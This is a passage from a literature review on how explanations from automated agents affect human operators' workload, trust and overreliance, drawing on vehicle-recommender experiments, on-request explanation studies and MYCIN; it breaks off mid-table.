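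In a yoked design, the partner may happen to need the same help as the chooser. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, a trial of support in an educational game, describes this as a weakness of such designs. This overlap would probably be common in the vehicle task, since most people find the same missions hard. The comparison would then miss part of the value of choice, which is that operators can get help when they personally need it. Researchers could include that benefit by using missions that are hard for different people for different reasons.

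Chance differences in skill are another problem, and matching can reduce them. In *An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses*, the researchers paired students with similar pretest scores, then gave one student in each pair the sequence of practice problems that the other had chosen. Participants in the vehicle task already do 20 practice missions without the recommender, and their performance on those missions could be used to pair them.

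Many pairs would also not show how well people choose. In Experiment 2, 33 of the 88 participants always or never selected high transparency. Partners of such participants would see one display throughout, as in a fixed condition, so a yoked experiment would need extra participants to make up for these pairs.

*Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface*, an experiment on learning movements, argues that a yoked group is useful only if people with control outperform people without it. By that rule, the Melbourne experiment needs a yoked group and the two later ones do not. But the rule would fail if two opposite effects cancelled out. Operators with control might read the explanation more carefully but open it too seldom. They would then do better than their yoked partners, but no better than people with the fixed high display. The results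 of Tatasciore and colleagues fit this account about as well as they fit the view that control has no effect.

If choosers did beat their partners, that result alone wouldn't show why. *Do it yourself*, a paper on how people learn concepts, describes two possible benefits of directing one's own learning: people may think harder about the material, or feeling in charge may motivate them. In the vehicle task, harder thinking should lead choosers to reject more of the wrong recommendations than their partners do. If choosers rated the recommender as more trustworthy but rejected no more of its wrong recommendations, the feeling of control would be the more likely cause.

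## Does more explanation overload the operator?

In experiments so far, more explanation usually hasn't overloaded operators. Those given a fuller explanation mostly reported the same workload as others or less, and in several experiments they decided faster. They also agreed with the agent more readily, so they may have saved some of that time and effort by checking less. Almost all of this evidence comes from fixed displays, which let operators ignore anything they don't want to read, unlike explanations they must step through in sequence.

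### What an explanation costs and what it saves

More explanation could overload the operator because each item takes time to read and attention to understand, and the operator's other work needs the same time and attention. In their systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) write that if following the agent draws on the same mental resources as the operator's own tasks, the combined demand can exceed what the operator has, and performance may suffer. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, add that people who get too much information may take in only part of it, or none.

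But an explanation can also save the operator work. Suppose the operator guarding the platform wants to check that the drone will arrive in nine minutes. Working it out from the map might take 40 seconds, while reading the agent's calculation and comparing it with the map might take 15, a saving of 25 seconds. An operator who would have accepted the plan without checking saves no time and may spend up to 15 seconds reading and checking the explanation.

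Whether more explanation means more work depends partly on what the operator would have done without it. Demand-driven transparency lets an operator who wasn't going to check skip the extra work, but sequential transparency requires that work at every alert, whether or not the operator would have checked.

### Experiments that varied the amount of explanation

The early experiments used military scenarios in which one person managed several vehicles with an agent's help. Tatasciore and colleagues count *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) among the studies in which more transparency made people use advice more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), participants defended a base with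 a mixed team of vehicles. Chen and colleagues review work by Stowers in which extra transparency slowed responses but did not raise rated workload.

The University of Western Australia group has since run a series of larger experiments with its vehicle task, and some found that workload fell. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 participants each completed 120 missions with either a medium or a high display. The medium display showed the recommender's final score for each vehicle, and the high display also showed how the recommender had calculated that score.

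For example, if rain raises a vehicle's fuel score from 30 to 40, the medium display shows only a bar with 40 in it. To check the 40, participants have to find the original 30 on the map, see whether the rain lies on the vehicle's route, and add 10. The high display shows the 30, the 10 and a rain symbol, so participants only have to compare them with the map.

Participants with the high display took 13.5 seconds on average to reach a correct decision, compared with 18.0 for the medium display. They rated their workload lower (53.0 out of 100, compared with 57.6) and scored more hits (94%, compared with 88%). Hits were strictly defined, so participants had to accept the correct plan and correctly judge whether the recommender's information was accurate. Participants with the high display were no better at rejecting incorrect recommendations.

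*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) added a group that received no explanation. Each of the 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The table gives averages across both sets of missions.

| Measure | No explanation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for correct decisions (seconds) | 14.2 | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| Workload (0–100) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |
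| Trust (1–5) | – | 2.14 | 2.57 |

As the amount of information increased, workload rose and then fell most of the way back. Comparing only the first two groups would suggest that explanations overload people, while comparing only the last two would suggest the opposite. Workload was 1.6 points higher with the high display than with no explanation. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from about 4 points lower to about 7 points higher, so the high display could still increase workload modestly.

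The comparison with no explanation has a weakness. After every mission, participants with the medium or high display had to say whether the information was accurate, while the others waited three seconds. Some of the extra time and effort may have gone into preparing for that question.

The clearest sign of overload came from the missions without recommendations, where participants who had extra information rated their workload higher than those who had none (d = 0.44) but chose the right vehicle no more often. On missions with recommendations, participants who also had the extra information chose better than those who had only the recommendation (d = 0.50), and their workload was not reliably higher. The graphs helped participants check a recommendation but apparently did not help them choose a vehicle without one.

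In the experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues published in 2024, 131 students used both the low and the high display, for 100 missions each. They had at most 25 seconds per mission, and the recommender was right 75% of the time.

| Measure | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
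| Time for correct decisions (seconds) | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

All the differences were significant except the one in correct rejections. Most were small, and workload fell by at most a fifth of a standard deviation. Per 100 missions, students accepted about four more of the 75 correct recommendations and rejected practically no more of the 25 wrong ones.

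Half of these students also saw whether the recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Seeing this didn't change workload, decision time or accuracy overall. Students were more likely to agree with the recommender when it was highly confident, but the confidence level didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

In their 2025 article, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments with the vehicle task, including the two on adaptable displays. They averaged the differences between the fixed low and fixed high displays using a random-effects model, which gives more weight to precise results and allows the true effect to vary between experiments. On average, the high display led to more hits, better sensitivity, faster correct decisions, lower workload and higher trust. It didn't improve correct rejections, and it made people more inclined to agree with the recommender. The workload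 and trust averages exclude one experiment, whose ratings mixed the two displays.

The pooled analysis is good evidence that this display works for this task, but weaker evidence about explanations in general, because all six experiments came from one laboratory and used much the same graphs. It also compares only low and high amounts of explanation, so it can't show whether an amount in between would have raised workload, as the medium display did in Gegoff and colleagues' study.

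### Is checking easier, or are operators checking less?

A detailed display could speed up decisions and lower workload by making checking easier, or by looking so thorough that people stop checking. The difference matters when the operator's job is to catch the agent's mistakes.

Students in the 2024 experiment became better at telling correct advice from incorrect. This higher sensitivity suggests that checking became easier for them, since agreeing more often would not by itself have raised it. But they also became more inclined to agree, which cancelled the benefit for wrong recommendations. If that inclination had stayed the same as with the low display, the standard formulas imply that the higher sensitivity would have let them catch about one more mistake in every 25.

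The stronger lean was defensible. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best c for these students would have been about −0.51, which is an even stronger lean than theirs.

Other results look more like reduced checking. In the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants with the high display rejected 76% of wrong recommendations when the recommender was 65% accurate, but only 65% when it was 90% accurate. The researchers suggest that people scrutinised the explanation less when they expected the advice to be right. The drop amounts to only about one extra mistake per person, because the more reliable recommender gave wrong advice on at most 12 of the 120 missions. With the medium display, correct rejections didn't depend on the recommender's reliability.

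Tatasciore and colleagues report that, in a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency increased bias towards agreeing, lowered the correct rejection rate and reduced sensitivity.

A pair of experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that helps a person supervise several robots, suggests that the content of an explanation can matter more than its length. In the second experiment, operators had complete information about their surroundings, and seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference to how complacent they were. When additional information made the situation ambiguous, they performed worse and decided faster. Trying to resolve the ambiguity should have slowed them down, so it looks as though they gave up and deferred to the agent. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not raise their overall workload, and they reported less mental demand, so a designer could not have detected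 the problem from the workload ratings alone.

Gegoff and colleagues propose tracking people's eyes or masking parts of the display to see what they look at. An interface with tabs would provide some of this evidence without extra equipment, by logging which parts of the explanation each operator opens before agreeing with the agent. The log would not show whether the operator understood those parts.

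### Why the results differ

Reviews of the wider literature find benefits on average, but the results vary a lot. The most recent meta-analysis, apart from the pooled vehicle experiments, appears to be Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023). *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that this meta-analysis found a large benefit of transparency for the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium benefit for their speed, and that transparency also made them depend on automation more. The systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments and finds an overall trend towards benefit, though the effects on workload and performance vary with the task and the type of agent. Sanneman and colleagues cite studies in which explanations lowered workload, raised it, or made little difference.

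Gegoff and colleagues attribute their good results to graphics. Other researchers typically explained the agent's reasoning in text, which takes longer to read than a rain symbol above a bar. This is plausible, but the studies also differ in their tasks and participants. A direct test would present the same content as text to one group and as graphics to another.

The overload claim also predicts that a fuller display becomes a handicap when operators are rushed or have other work. The evidence doesn't support a prediction that strong. Tatasciore and colleagues report that the high display failed to offset the loss of accuracy caused by time pressure or a competing manual task. But one of the pooled experiments varied the time available, and sensitivity in that experiment was still higher with the high display than with the low one.

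Practice probably accounts for some of the variation, as it seemed to in the second 2025 experiment, and ability probably does too. In unpublished data that Tatasciore and colleagues mention, the high display helped people more if they were good at staying focused and ignoring distractions. Some people could therefore have been overloaded even where the average shows no overload.

Most of the participants were students, and their results may not apply to professionals who already know what to look for. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested a more relevant group of 34 nautical navigators, who had to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings.

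The measure of workload is another weak point. The vehicle experiments relied on ratings of a single task, but the overload claim is about how much capacity operators have left for everything else. Researchers can measure spare capacity by seeing how well people do a second task. Ratings can evidently differ from this measure. In the RoboLeader experiment, operators reported less mental demand when they could see the agent's reasoning, but their performance on a secondary task did not improve.

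Transparency may help less when an agent acts on its own. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three experiments on plant operations. Transparency helped people in the first two, where the automation controlled individual components, but not in the third, where an agent with its own displays took over whole procedures. The researchers warn against assuming that what works for components will work for agents. Choosing between Plan A and Plan B is closer to checking a component than to following an agent through a long procedure, so the vehicle results may be too optimistic for more autonomous systems.

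### Explaining before and after the mission

Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, has a more basic objection to explaining decisions as they happen. Operators who have to follow the agent's reasoning for every decision spend much of the effort that automation was meant to save. Miller proposes moving explanation to before the mission, when operators can learn how the agent makes decisions, and after it, when they can review what it did.

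The vehicle experiments are partial evidence against this objection. People with the high display decided faster than people with the low or medium display, so explaining a decision at the moment of use doesn't always slow people down. But people with no explanation were at least as fast as those with the high display (14.2 seconds, compared with 15.7), so the high display didn't save time compared with giving no explanation.

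Participants in the experiments also received explanations beforehand. In the 2023 experiment, they watched 20 minutes of training on the recommender and its display before their first mission with it. They may have been able to make quick checks later only because they already knew how the recommender worked and what its mistakes looked like. A sequential explanation that repeats this background at every alert would waste time, but a short briefing followed by the details of each case might not.

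Two experiments by Pharmer and colleagues come close to comparing explanation before a task with explanation during it. Students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with advice from an aid called Caskade. In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that Caskade's advice was based on safety, efficiency and the maritime rules, which favour turning right. They followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, against the rules, compared with 48% in an earlier study without this explanation. They followed 68% of its wrong advice, compared with 85% in the earlier study.

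In the second experiment, 56 students had a similar briefing, and half of them also saw a confidence value beside each recommendation. These values made no detectable difference. Students who saw them followed 75% of recommendations to turn, and the other students followed 72%.

This fits Miller's proposal, but the evidence is thin, and neither experiment measured workload. The earlier study also used a version of Caskade's algorithm that did not take the rules into account, so people may have followed the new version because its advice made more sense to them. The confidence values ranged only from 65% to 80% and came without reasons, so they are a poor test of explaining during a task.

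Explanation in advance also can't tell the operator that today's wind reading is an hour old, only that the agent relies on wind readings and sometimes uses old ones. A review after the mission could reveal the old reading, but by then the vessel has reached the platform. Miller's proposal therefore seems best suited to explaining how the agent generally works, leaving only the facts specific to the case for the moment of decision.

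### A mathematical account of the trade-off

Sanneman and colleagues describe the trade-off between understanding and workload using the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what is useful for prediction. They apply it to explanations of an agent's reward function, which assigns a value to each situation and so determines what the agent tries to achieve.

One of their examples is a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1. A complete explanation would give the reward of every square. A simpler one puts the squares into a few groups and describes each group as good or bad. The best grouping maximises

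I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

Here X is the situation (which square), Y is its reward, and Z is the group the explanation assigns the square to. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. I(Y; Z) is the explanation's informativeness, or how much the group reveals about the reward. I(X; Z) is the explanation's complexity, or how much the group reveals about the exact square.

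If all 25 squares are in one group, complexity is 0 bits. Two groups of 12 and 13 give about 1 bit, and 25 separate squares give log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. The weight β sets how much each bit of complexity counts against a grouping. At β = 0.5, a finer grouping is worthwhile only if each extra bit of complexity adds more than half a bit of information about rewards. A higher β favours fewer, coarser groups. At β = 1 or above, no grouping scores higher than a single group, because the explanation can't give more information about the rewards than about the squares that determine them.

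In their experiments, the researchers measured distortion instead of informativeness. Distortion is the average squared error of the best guess of a square's reward based on its group. They made some groupings deliberately unhelpful, such as vertical strips that had little to do with the rewards, which let them vary distortion while keeping complexity the same.

Fifty-one people completed the grid version, and 47 completed a version in which the rewards depended on colours. After each of two explanations, they ranked features by importance, chose a path to collect the most reward, and answered the NASA-TLX questions. The researchers expected lower distortion to improve understanding and higher complexity to increase workload. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

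| Rewards | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, falling with distance from the best square | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Colours, changing smoothly | −0.47 | Weak | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Colours, changing in jumps | −0.40 | Weak | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

The evidence linking distortion to understanding is much stronger than the evidence linking complexity to workload, which was significant in only one of the four cases. The p-values for colours also appear to come from one-sided tests. With 45 people in the analysis, two-sided tests would give about 0.11 and 0.24. However, workload rose significantly with complexity in both versions when the researchers combined the two cases in each version and allowed for differences between individuals.

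If the relationship holds, a designer can decide how much workload is acceptable, find the complexity that produces it, and then choose the explanation with the least distortion. For the platform operator, this might mean replacing separate lines on wind, rain and visibility with "weather adds two minutes", provided the three matter only because of the delay they cause. However, the operator would no longer see that a wind reading was old, because the method discards whatever doesn't help predict the quantity the designer selected. The method also requires knowing the true reward function, and the exact calculation becomes slow for large problems.

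The participants had no time limit, no other task and no advice to accept or reject, so the study measured the effort of absorbing an explanation but not the effort it could save. Gegoff and colleagues' high display contained more information than their medium display, yet people found it less demanding, apparently because they did not have to reconstruct the calculation themselves. To predict operators' workload, the formula would also need a term for the work the explanation leaves to them.

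## When do operators ask for an explanation, and when do they fail to ask?

Operators tend to ask for an explanation when the advice looks wrong or the case looks hard, and they ask more often when asking is easy. They have no reason to ask when an error looks normal, which is the main weakness of providing explanations on request. Most of the evidence comes from office and online tasks rather than vehicle supervision, and in some studies people saw explanations without requesting them.

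### Asking WHY in early expert systems

Explanations on request date back to the 1970s. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections, asked questions about the patient and let the physician respond by typing WHY. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the project, WHY began as a debugging command called RULE, which displayed the program's current rule in computer code. The developers realised that showing physicians the same rule in English would partly justify the question. They later renamed the command WHY, let physicians repeat it to move up the chain of reasoning, and added HOW to move down it.

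*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. Typing WHY displays the rule that, given the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen, an infection from outside hospital would be strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY shows that MYCIN needs the family to identify the organism. HOW displays the rule behind the oxygen claim. For the stain, HOW produces only "You said so", because the physician had entered that result earlier.

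The physician could stop after any step or use one answer to decide what to ask next, much like the people who controlled the flow of information in Ariely's camera experiments. Scott and colleagues also wanted novices to be able to use the system without spending a long time learning how to ask. But a WHY in mid-consultation explained only why MYCIN needed a fact. To find out why its final advice was sound, physicians had to type a question in ordinary English.

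In a later survey, 200 physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program, but saying so in a survey takes little effort. Asking for information also took little effort for the graduate students who wrote down questions for imaginary systems in Vorm's *Assessing Demand for Transparency in Intelligent Systems Using Machine Learning*. They expected the information they wanted to depend on how critical the decision was, but the risk labels in the vehicle task had no reliable effect on what students actually opened.

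### Effort and anomalies

In their 1999 review, *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat conclude that people don't use explanations that take "too much" effort to get. They advise designers to show explanations automatically if this is fairly unobtrusive, or to provide them through hypertext links.

Mao's 1995 thesis, *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, compared two systems that held the same information, one with hypertext links and the other with conventional linear text. Twenty-six professionals and 29 students each used one of the systems to work on a financial analysis problem. Both novices and experts requested more of the "deep" explanations, which supplied background knowledge of the field, when they had links. A low request rate may therefore reflect the interface as much as the operator's needs. But the interface can't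 fully explain the vehicle experiments, where students usually left the fuller display closed although it was easy to open, perhaps to avoid the effort of reading it.

Gregor and Benbasat say explanations matter to people when they notice an anomaly, want to learn, or lack knowledge they need for the problem. Mao and Benbasat (2000), in *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, analysed what users of a financial system said as they worked and found support for the first of these. Users requested explanations when something in the output seemed odd and they had trouble understanding it.

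People also ask more when they have to contribute to the solution. Gregor, in *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving*, studied 41 users of a financial planning system and found that they used more explanations on problems that they had to solve together with the system. The effect was stronger among those who had explored the explanations more in an earlier guided stage. An operator who only accepts or rejects finished plans may therefore ask less than one who helps to build them. Guided practice might lead operators to ask more, although the users who explored more may already have been more inclined to ask.

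Operators ask about an anomaly only if they notice it. If the hour-old wind reading in the drone example had produced a believable arrival time of 12 minutes instead of nine, the operator who checked the inputs would probably not have opened that tab.

### Weighing effort against benefit

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice. People can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, check it, or solve the problem themselves. They weigh the effort of each option against what they expect to gain, though not necessarily consciously. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier.

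The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. The five studies had 731 participants, and the researchers used some participants' data in more than one study.

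| Study | People | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of maze, and whether the route appeared | The route reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | 340 | Route highlighted on the maze or written as directions | Less over-reliance with highlighting |
| 3 | 286 | How obvious the route made the AI's mistakes | No over-reliance with the most obvious version |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 or 50 cents per correct maze | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
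| 5 | 76 | The reward people would give up for an explanation | They gave up more in harder mazes and for highlighting |

In Study 1, people who weren't shown the route accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Difficulty therefore seems to make people check less, unless an explanation makes checking easier. People given written directions such as "left, up, right" relied on the AI about as much as people given no explanation.

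Study 3 is weaker support for the theory than it looks. In the version that made errors easiest to see, the route turned blue after passing through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. But an agent that could detect its own mistakes and mark them in blue could avoid them instead. Real explanations can also look sound when the conclusion is wrong, as when an agent reasons correctly from an old wind reading.

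The first four studies showed participants explanations they hadn't asked for, so they provide evidence about how people use explanations rather than when they request them. Study 5 comes closest to testing requests. Participants repeatedly chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller reward for solving it with the suggestion and an explanation. The smaller reward changed after each choice until the two options seemed about equally good. On average, participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

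Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the credits as the value of the effort saved. But participants earned credits only for correct answers, so they may also have given up credits for a better chance of being right. Someone who expected to be right 80% of the time without the explanation and 95% with it should accept as little as 84 credits, even if effort didn't matter to them. The rule for adjusting the reward also looks faulty as printed. If a person always chose the explanation, the offer would settle near 33 credits instead of falling towards zero, so the study may underestimate how much some people valued the explanation.

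For demand-driven transparency, the theory predicts that operators will request more explanations when a case is hard to check unaided, when the explanation is easy to read, and when a mistake would have serious consequences. The vehicle experiments don't fit the third prediction, but they do fit the first, since students opened the fuller display on missions they had rated as harder.

### When is an explanation worth five seconds?

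An invented example shows how trust affects the decision to ask. Suppose reading an explanation takes 5 seconds and raises the operator's chance of catching an error from 50% to 70%. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, reading catches an extra error in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If an uncaught error costs C seconds of extra work, asking pays when

0.04 × C > 5, or C > 5 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 125 seconds.

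An operator who trusts the agent too much asks for too few explanations. If they believe the agent is wrong only 5% of the time, they would calculate that an explanation is worth reading only when an error wastes more than 5 / (0.05 × 0.2) = 500 seconds. If an error actually wastes 300 seconds, they skip explanations that are worth reading. Over 100 recommendations, reading every explanation would take 500 seconds and catch four more errors, saving 1,200 seconds. Overtrust changes the decision only when an error wastes between 125 and 500 seconds. If an error wastes an hour, even this operator should ask.

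Asking too little can also keep trust too high. Suppose uncaught errors never come to light. An operator who never reads the explanations notices errors in 10% of cases, half the true rate, and may conclude that asking is worthwhile only above 250 seconds. An operator who always reads them notices errors in 14% of cases and would set the threshold at about 179 seconds, which is closer but still too high.

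Demand-driven transparency could beat a fixed sequence because it lets operators treat cases differently. Suppose a quarter of cases look odd and the agent is wrong in half of them, but in only 10% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 20%, but reading an explanation is worthwhile only if an error loses the operator more than 50 seconds in an odd case or 250 seconds in an ordinary one. If an error loses 150 seconds, an operator who reads only the explanations of odd cases gains 250 seconds per 100 recommendations, while one who has to read them all gains 100. If an error loses more than 250 seconds, reading everything is best, and being allowed to skip explanations can only make the result worse. The advantage also disappears if the operator can't tell which cases are odd.

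The example leaves out the risk that an explanation makes an operator reject good advice. The agent is right 80% of the time, so if reading explanations leads the operator to reject an extra 2% of correct recommendations, that affects 1.6% of all cases. If rejecting a good plan does as much harm as accepting a bad one, the threshold rises from 125 seconds to 5 / (0.04 − 0.016), or about 208 seconds.

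Explanations can also help operators accept good advice and decide faster, as the fuller display did in the 2024 vehicle experiment. A calculation that counts only caught errors leaves out both benefits.

The example also leaves out the effort of deciding whether to ask, as well as anything the operator learns from one explanation that helps with later cases. It weights every second equally, although five seconds may matter far more when a vessel is approaching or another drone needs attention.

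### Who asks?

Personality has only weakly predicted who asks for an explanation. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025), 810 volunteers judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, they could request ChatGPT's verdict and then its explanation. On average, they requested the verdict for 30% of statements and the explanation for 23%, or about three-quarters of the explanations available to them. About a third of the volunteers never requested an explanation.

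The researchers expected people's decision habits to affect their requests. Volunteers with a strong tendency to leave decisions to others ("buckpassing") requested the verdict for 33% of statements, compared with 25% for those with a weak tendency. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06) when the researchers allowed for age, education, knowledge and views of AI. Neither buckpassing nor vigilance, the habit of searching thoroughly before deciding, predicted whether people opened an explanation.

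These habits did predict how long people took once they had opened one. The average was 14 seconds, including the final decision. People took 0.4 seconds less for each extra point on the 12-point buckpassing scale and 0.5 seconds more for each extra point of vigilance. A typical difference between people on either scale therefore meant little more than a second. Together, all the personal characteristics in the model, including age and education, explained only about 2% of the variation in time.

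In Mei and colleagues' study, people who rated their knowledge of nutrition above average requested ChatGPT's verdict less often than the others. They may have needed it less or overestimated what they knew, but the figures for requests don't show which.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that people who requested help were less confident. Cau and Spano suggest that seeking help may undermine confidence, but doubt could equally have led people to seek help. People with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, were more confident. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about curiosity and exploration were also more confident, and requested help less often.

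Curious people asked less, which seems odd, but they may have preferred to work out the answer themselves, or their confidence may have made help seem unnecessary. Cau and Spano found these patterns in a post-hoc analysis, so the patterns need confirming. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that need for cognition changed how much explanations reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes.

Whether operators ask for an explanation seems to depend more on the case than on how curious they are, since both difficulty and apparent anomalies prompt requests. It would therefore be premature to use curiosity scores to choose operators for a display that gives explanations on request.

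### Explanations that people barely read

Showing explanations in a fixed order doesn't ensure that people read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this last step. That figure may include the quarter of the 283 participants who got no explanation, in which case it overstates how often people skimmed one.

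As a test, the researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the incorrect option. Of those who saw the explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The researchers concluded that they had hidden it too well, and it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, so the result doesn't prove that participants ignored explanations generally.

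Participants spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) had already proposed that agreement with the system, expertise and the type of explanation influence whether people seek explanations.

Reading less after agreement is reasonable if the operator and the AI make independent mistakes. Participants' first choices were right about 65.5% of the time, and the AI was right about 73% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the AI would be wrong in about 16% of cases where they agreed and 41% where they disagreed. With the five-second explanation from the invented example, asking would be worthwhile after agreement if a mistake would waste more than about 153 seconds, but after disagreement the threshold would be only 61 seconds.

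However, the operator's mistakes and the agent's often aren't independent. If they rely on the same outdated wind reading, they will make the same mistake and agree. The operator then feels the least need for an explanation, even though this is when the inputs screen would be most useful.

Participants got 75.1% of final choices right when they decided in less than two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than 20. People presumably spent longer on harder cases, so the difference doesn't show that reading made them less accurate. A glance may often have been enough, so the time spent on an explanation is a poor measure of whether someone used it well.

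### Knowing enough or missing the problem

An operator may leave an explanation closed because they already know what it contains, or because they don't realise that anything is wrong. The log looks the same in both cases. An operator may also suspect a problem but decide that checking is too much trouble. The table shows how one could tell these three cases apart.

| Why the operator doesn't ask | Confidence before deciding | Response to wrong advice | If the explanation opens anyway | If it becomes quicker to read |
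|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows enough | High | Usually rejects it | Few decisions change | Few extra requests |
| Misses the problem | High | Usually accepts it | Catches more errors | Few extra requests |
| Finds checking too much trouble | Low | Often accepts it | Catches more errors | More requests |

Researchers can't use confidence ratings alone to tell an operator who knows enough from one who misses the problem, because both feel sure. They also need cases where the advice is wrong. They could ask the operator questions during the task, such as how old the wind reading is, but this might alert the operator to the problem.

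A better test would open some of the skipped explanations at random. Suppose a group of operators skips 600 explanations, and the advice is wrong in 60 of those cases. Before each decision becomes final, the system opens the explanation in a random half of the cases, including 30 where the advice is wrong. If the operators reject 24 of the 30 wrong recommendations without the explanation and 25 of the other 30 with it, they mostly knew enough to decide without it. If they reject 12 without it and 24 with it, they were skipping explanations they needed. A second experiment with explanations that are quicker to read would show whether operators skipped them because of the effort.

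Operators might start waiting for the system to open explanations for them, so it should do this rarely at first, and researchers should check whether requests fall. Tatasciore and colleagues could also use their first experiment, where students rated each mission's difficulty before choosing a display, to roughly estimate how often students missed a problem. They could count the missions that a student rated as easy, left on the low display, and got wrong by accepting bad advice. Those are the most likely cases of a student missing the problem, although some may be careless mistakes that the fuller display wouldn't have prevented.

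## Does explanation on request make trust more accurate or only higher?

The experiments so far don't show that explanation on request makes trust more accurate. Having to ask for advice, or decide before seeing it, changes how often people follow it. But where they caught more of the agent's mistakes, they tended to use less of its good advice, and vice versa.

### Two hypotheses about asking

The Melbourne students trusted the agent more when they could choose which parts of the explanation to open. Perhaps asking makes people think before they accept advice, so that their trust depends more on how good the advice is. Or perhaps an agent that answers on request merely feels more trustworthy. The two hypotheses predict different results:

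| Hypothesis | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking makes people think | As much or more | More | Closer to what the agent deserves, so higher or lower |
| Answering on request feels trustworthy | More | As much or less | Higher, whatever the agent deserves |

People who only become warier fit neither row. They reject more wrong advice but also more correct advice, so their bias (c) changes while their sensitivity (d′) stays the same. An experiment that reports only over-reliance can't distinguish them from people who are thinking harder.

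Trust ratings of a single agent can't show which hypothesis is right either, since higher ratings fit both. Giving some operators a reliable agent and others an unreliable one would be more informative. Explanations on request should widen the gap between the two groups' trust ratings if asking makes people think, but raise both groups' ratings if it only creates a good impression. Each of the three sets of experiments below used an AI with only one level of accuracy, so none made this comparison.

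### What happened when people had to ask or wait

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an influential early test of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think when they make a decision. Its 199 participants looked at a picture of a meal, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for that ingredient. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out.

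The experiments differ in what they withheld at first. The table compares each design with one that showed everything immediately.

| Design | Withheld at first | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Rated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues: three forcing designs, pooled | Advice and explanation | Probably slightly fewer correct decisions | More correct decisions | No reliable difference |
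| Kokje and colleagues, 1a: advice on request | Advice (no explanation existed) | Fewer correct decisions | No reliable difference | Not measured |
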